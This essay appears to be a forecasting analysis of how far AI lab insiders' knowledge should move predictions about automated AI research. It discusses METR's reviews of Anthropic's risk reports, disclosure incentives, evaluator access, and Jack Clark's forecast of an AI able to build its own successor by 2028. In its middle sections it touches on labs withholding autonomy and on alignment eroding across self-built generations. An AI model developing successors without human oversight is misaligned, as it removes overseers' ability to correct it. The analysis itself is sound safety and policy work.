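A doubling of the pace also matters for Anthropic's scaling policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, 12 weeks after the risk report and 16 weeks after 15 July.

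Selective disclosure can make a lab's progress look slower or faster than it is. A lab may want its progress to look fast if it is about to sell shares, or slow if it is close to a threshold in its own safety rules. No public evidence shows that Anthropic chose its words for either reason, but a forecaster should consider both incentives before adjusting a lab's figure in either direction.

### Other ways to check a lab

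METR's review of Anthropic's February report shows how much an evaluator can find by asking questions. METR says Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of an internal review. METR found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because there was no public sign that the model had automated a key field.

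A lab's conclusion can therefore be right even when its published argument is poor, and evaluators may need other evidence to tell whether it is. METR's *Updates* list five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, enough for readers to start comparing one report with the next.

OpenAI has published more numbers itself. Its figures on research agents include many weak results, such as a 25% success rate on code for running finished models. But OpenAI chose the method, and its own classifier decides which tasks count. It published its log-perplexity chart only after the loss had fallen sharply, though the chart includes the flat years. If OpenAI committed to publishing the loss of every future frontier model within a month of training, whatever the result, the next figure would be much better evidence than the last.

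California's SB-53 requires some reporting, but it exempts companies' filings on the models they use internally from public-records requests. A company can also assess the risk of its models without estimating how fast they are improving. So the filings may help officials, but they probably won't help outside forecasters much.

Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* explains that transparency laws are meant as a first step, giving policymakers the evidence for stricter rules later. The article argues that this is too slow if Amodei is right that powerful AI is one or two years away.

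Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Sam Altman supports giving them access like an employee's, and Amodei has named METR as a suitable evaluator. McCandlish says METR's autumn study was separate from this plan, though he thinks it shows why evaluators are a good idea. Permanent evaluators could record a prediction before a training run finishes, and every test, including the ones the lab never mentions. But METR already had very good access, so the public will gain little from more of it unless evaluators can also publish more of what they find.

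| Form of disclosure | Who can examine the underlying records | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own figures | OpenAI | Numbers, with methods and exclusions that OpenAI chose |
| METR's review of the February report | METR, for some of them | A critique of the argument and a separate judgement |
| METR's autumn study | METR, for most of what it requested | Conclusions and a minority of the best evidence |
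| SB-53 filings | Companies; the state gets summaries | Very little |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators, if the labs keep their promise | Not yet clear |

Each of these checks is only partly independent of the labs. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but labs give it access and free use of their models, and could withdraw both. A forecaster should still give METR's conclusions more weight than a lab's own announcement, because METR could look for evidence against those conclusions.

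### What Clark predicted

Jack Clark's forecast is a good test of these ideas because he is a senior insider and gave dates and probabilities. In May 2026, he wrote that AI research with no human involved had a "60%+" chance of happening by the end of 2028. He defined this as "an AI system powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor".

The definition is easier to meet than it sounds in most summaries, because the system has to be able to build a successor but doesn't have to have built one. A lab could have such a system and refuse to let it work unsupervised. Clark gives a reason for caution when he points out that an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate would be only about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. If a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a system will be able to build its successor by the end of 2028, her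 probability that one will have actually done so must be lower, because a lab would also have to allow it and finish the training in time.

The words "could plausibly" also make the forecast hard to score. A stricter version would require a lab to give a system a goal and a budget, leave it alone, and get back a frontier model that beats its predecessor on tests chosen beforehand. Clark expects a simpler demonstration with a non-frontier model first, within a year or two of his essay. If none has appeared by May 2028, that would be a good reason to lower the odds of the forecast coming true by the end of that year.

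His other figure also has an ambiguous date. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives it as 30% "by 2027", which could mean the start or the end of the year. gentic.news interprets it as the end, which makes more sense because Clark didn't expect the event in 2026. Together, the two figures imply that if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2027, it has a 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43% chance of happening in 2028.

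Clark says he bases his reasoning primarily on public information, such as research papers and released products. His forecast is therefore weaker evidence of hidden breakthroughs than his job suggests. What he has seen at Anthropic may still have made him more confident in the public trends, but an outsider can examine most of his argument and decide whether it justifies his 60% estimate.

### The cruxes of Clark's forecast

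Clark argues that AI can already do much, and perhaps all, of the engineering that AI development requires. He then argues that progress in the field comes mostly from patient engineering and only occasionally from a brilliant idea. Researchers make a system bigger, find out what breaks, fix it and repeat. If that is right, a fairly uncreative AI could still improve itself, though more slowly than a creative one. The forecast also depends on whether the research keeps getting faster, whether there are enough chips and whether anything stops the work.

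The table applies the four checks to each crux.

| Crux | Does a lab hold data? | Would it differ between short and long timelines? | Is the link stable? | Do outsiders know already? | What lab data does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI do the engineering? | Yes | A little | Yes | Mostly | Nearly settles it |
| Is progress mostly engineering? | Yes, in records of past gains | Yes | Perhaps not, if easy gains run out | No | Informs it |
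| Can AI choose and judge research? | Some, and it could collect more | Yes, a lot | Fairly | Only partly | Informs it most |
| Will research keep accelerating? | Yes, for one company | Yes | For the next few models | Partly, through METR | Informs it |
| Will there be enough chips? | For its own orders | A little | For its own training | Mostly | Informs it |
| Will anything stop the work? | For its own tests and rules | A little | No | Often as well as the lab | Leaves it open |

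Labs have their best data on engineering, but this data should change an informed outsider's forecast very little, because Clark's public evidence is already strong. The best score on a test of reproducing published research from its code rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. The best score on a set of machine-learning competitions rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in 16 months. His weakest engineering example was a test of further training for small models, where AI systems scored 25% to 28% in April 2026 and people scored 51%. Both sides would expect newer models to do better on this test, even without an insider's report.

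The claim that progress is mostly engineering is much more interesting to check from inside. Anthropic has records of how much each change improved its training and who was responsible. Staff could rank the changes of the past two years by size of gain and have researchers sort them into routine improvements and new ideas. Clark's argument would look weak if the ten largest gains made up 80% of the total and nearly all were new ideas, and strong if hundreds of small fixes made up most of it. METR saw records of which staff were credited with progress, but nobody has published a breakdown like this.

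Evidence on whether AI can choose and judge research is improving but mixed. When Clark wrote, he thought AI couldn't yet invent radical new ideas. Since then, models have solved open mathematical problems, and some OpenAI researchers have credited the company's coding agent with useful insights. METR found no major autonomous contributions by AI to the most important parts of training at Anthropic, but ETV Bharat reports that researchers there described "signs of life".

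Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, according to Brinsa. One researcher said colleagues had started testing ideas they used to skip because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If people with access to the same company's data disagree about the past year, forecasters should be wary of claims that the data settles what will happen over the next two years.

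### How much one good result should change the forecast

Suppose an outsider breaks the Clark forecast into three conditions. The probabilities are illustrative, and each assumes that the earlier conditions hold. She gives a 90% chance that AI can do all the engineering by the end of 2028, 50% that it can also choose and judge research well enough, and 85% that neither a chip shortage nor a halt delays it past the deadline. Her forecast is

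0.90 × 0.50 × 0.85 ≈ 38%.

If a lab proved to her that AI could do all the engineering, the 90% would become 100% and her forecast would rise to about 43%. Now suppose the lab instead ran the blind test of 50 complete research projects described earlier, and its agents did well. If she thinks such a result is three times as likely when AI will have good enough research judgement by 2028, the 50% becomes 75%:

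0.90 × 0.75 × 0.85 ≈ 57%.

That is close to Clark's figure. So a single experiment could make an insider's forecast differ from an outsider's by about 20 points, provided it tested the right thing and the lab would have published a bad result too.

### A claim about the whole economy

Insiders sometimes also claim that AI will transform most of the economy by 2030, but Clark's essay doesn't. He warns that as AI speeds up some work, other steps, such as drug trials, will limit overall progress. He calls this an "Amdahl's Law" for the economy, after the computing rule that the slowest part of a job limits how fast the whole can go.

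The claim is too vague to forecast until someone defines "transform". One possible version is that by the end of 2030, AI does at least half of the work, weighted by wages, that Americans were paid to do in 2025. That threshold is high. In the mildest of Anthropic's scenarios for 2030, AI does about 4% of the economy's work. Much paid work is also physical, so to reach half, AI would have to either operate a lot of robots or do nearly all of the desk work.

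The forecaster can keep her first two probabilities, since the later deadline makes them easier to meet and the wider range of professions makes them harder. She gives 60% to enough chips and power with no long halt, and 10% to firms handing over half of all paid work in time:

0.90 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 2.7%.

The same research experiment would raise this to about 4%, even if she assumes that good judgement in AI research carries over fully to medicine, law and management. If evidence from firms instead tripled the odds of fast adoption over slow adoption, the probability of fast adoption would rise from 10% to 25% and her forecast would rise to almost 7%.

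| Crux | AI able to build its successor by the end of 2028 | AI does half of paid work by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-specified work | Lab data nearly settles it | Informs it, best for software |
| Open-ended judgement | Informs it strongly | Informs it weakly outside AI research |
| Continued research acceleration | Informs it | Informs it, but better models are not enough |
| Chips and power | Informs it for one lab | Leaves most of it open |
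| Adoption by firms | Not needed | Informs it for the lab's own customers |
| Robots and other physical limits | Not needed | Leaves it open |
| Laws, funding and halts | Leaves most of it open | Leaves it open |
| Forecast before and after the experiment | 38% → 57% | 2.7% → 4% |

Someone who agrees with Leopold Aschenbrenner that capable AI will make its own adoption easier should raise their economic forecast further. If the experiment also raised their estimate of the chance of fast adoption from 10% to 20%, the forecast would reach about 8%. But that extra increase depends on a theory about firms, and an insider who makes it should be able to defend it with evidence from firms, since access to an unreleased model doesn't make them an expert on how insurers reorganise.

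### What to ask for and what to measure elsewhere

A policymaker or evaluator who can ask a lab for only a few things should ask for these:

- The date each new model became available to most employees, with its score on a measure the lab was already publishing. METR had such dates at Anthropic, and they put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.
- All results, good and bad, from a fixed set of complete research projects judged without knowing who did the work.
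- The number of times people had to step in during each large training run, and what they had to decide.
- A breakdown of recent efficiency gains into a few large ideas and many small fixes, shown in confidence to evaluators if the lab won't publish it.
- A central estimate and range for research acceleration, instead of a statement that it is above or below some threshold.

For forecasts about the economy, the more useful measurements come from other places:

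- Surveys of how long firms take to trust an agent with a whole process, including firms that buy from no lab.
- Planned shipments from memory makers, and the data centres that grid operators have approved for connection.
- Production figures for robots and their parts.
- The progress of bills and court cases, and the terms on which investors lend to labs and their suppliers.
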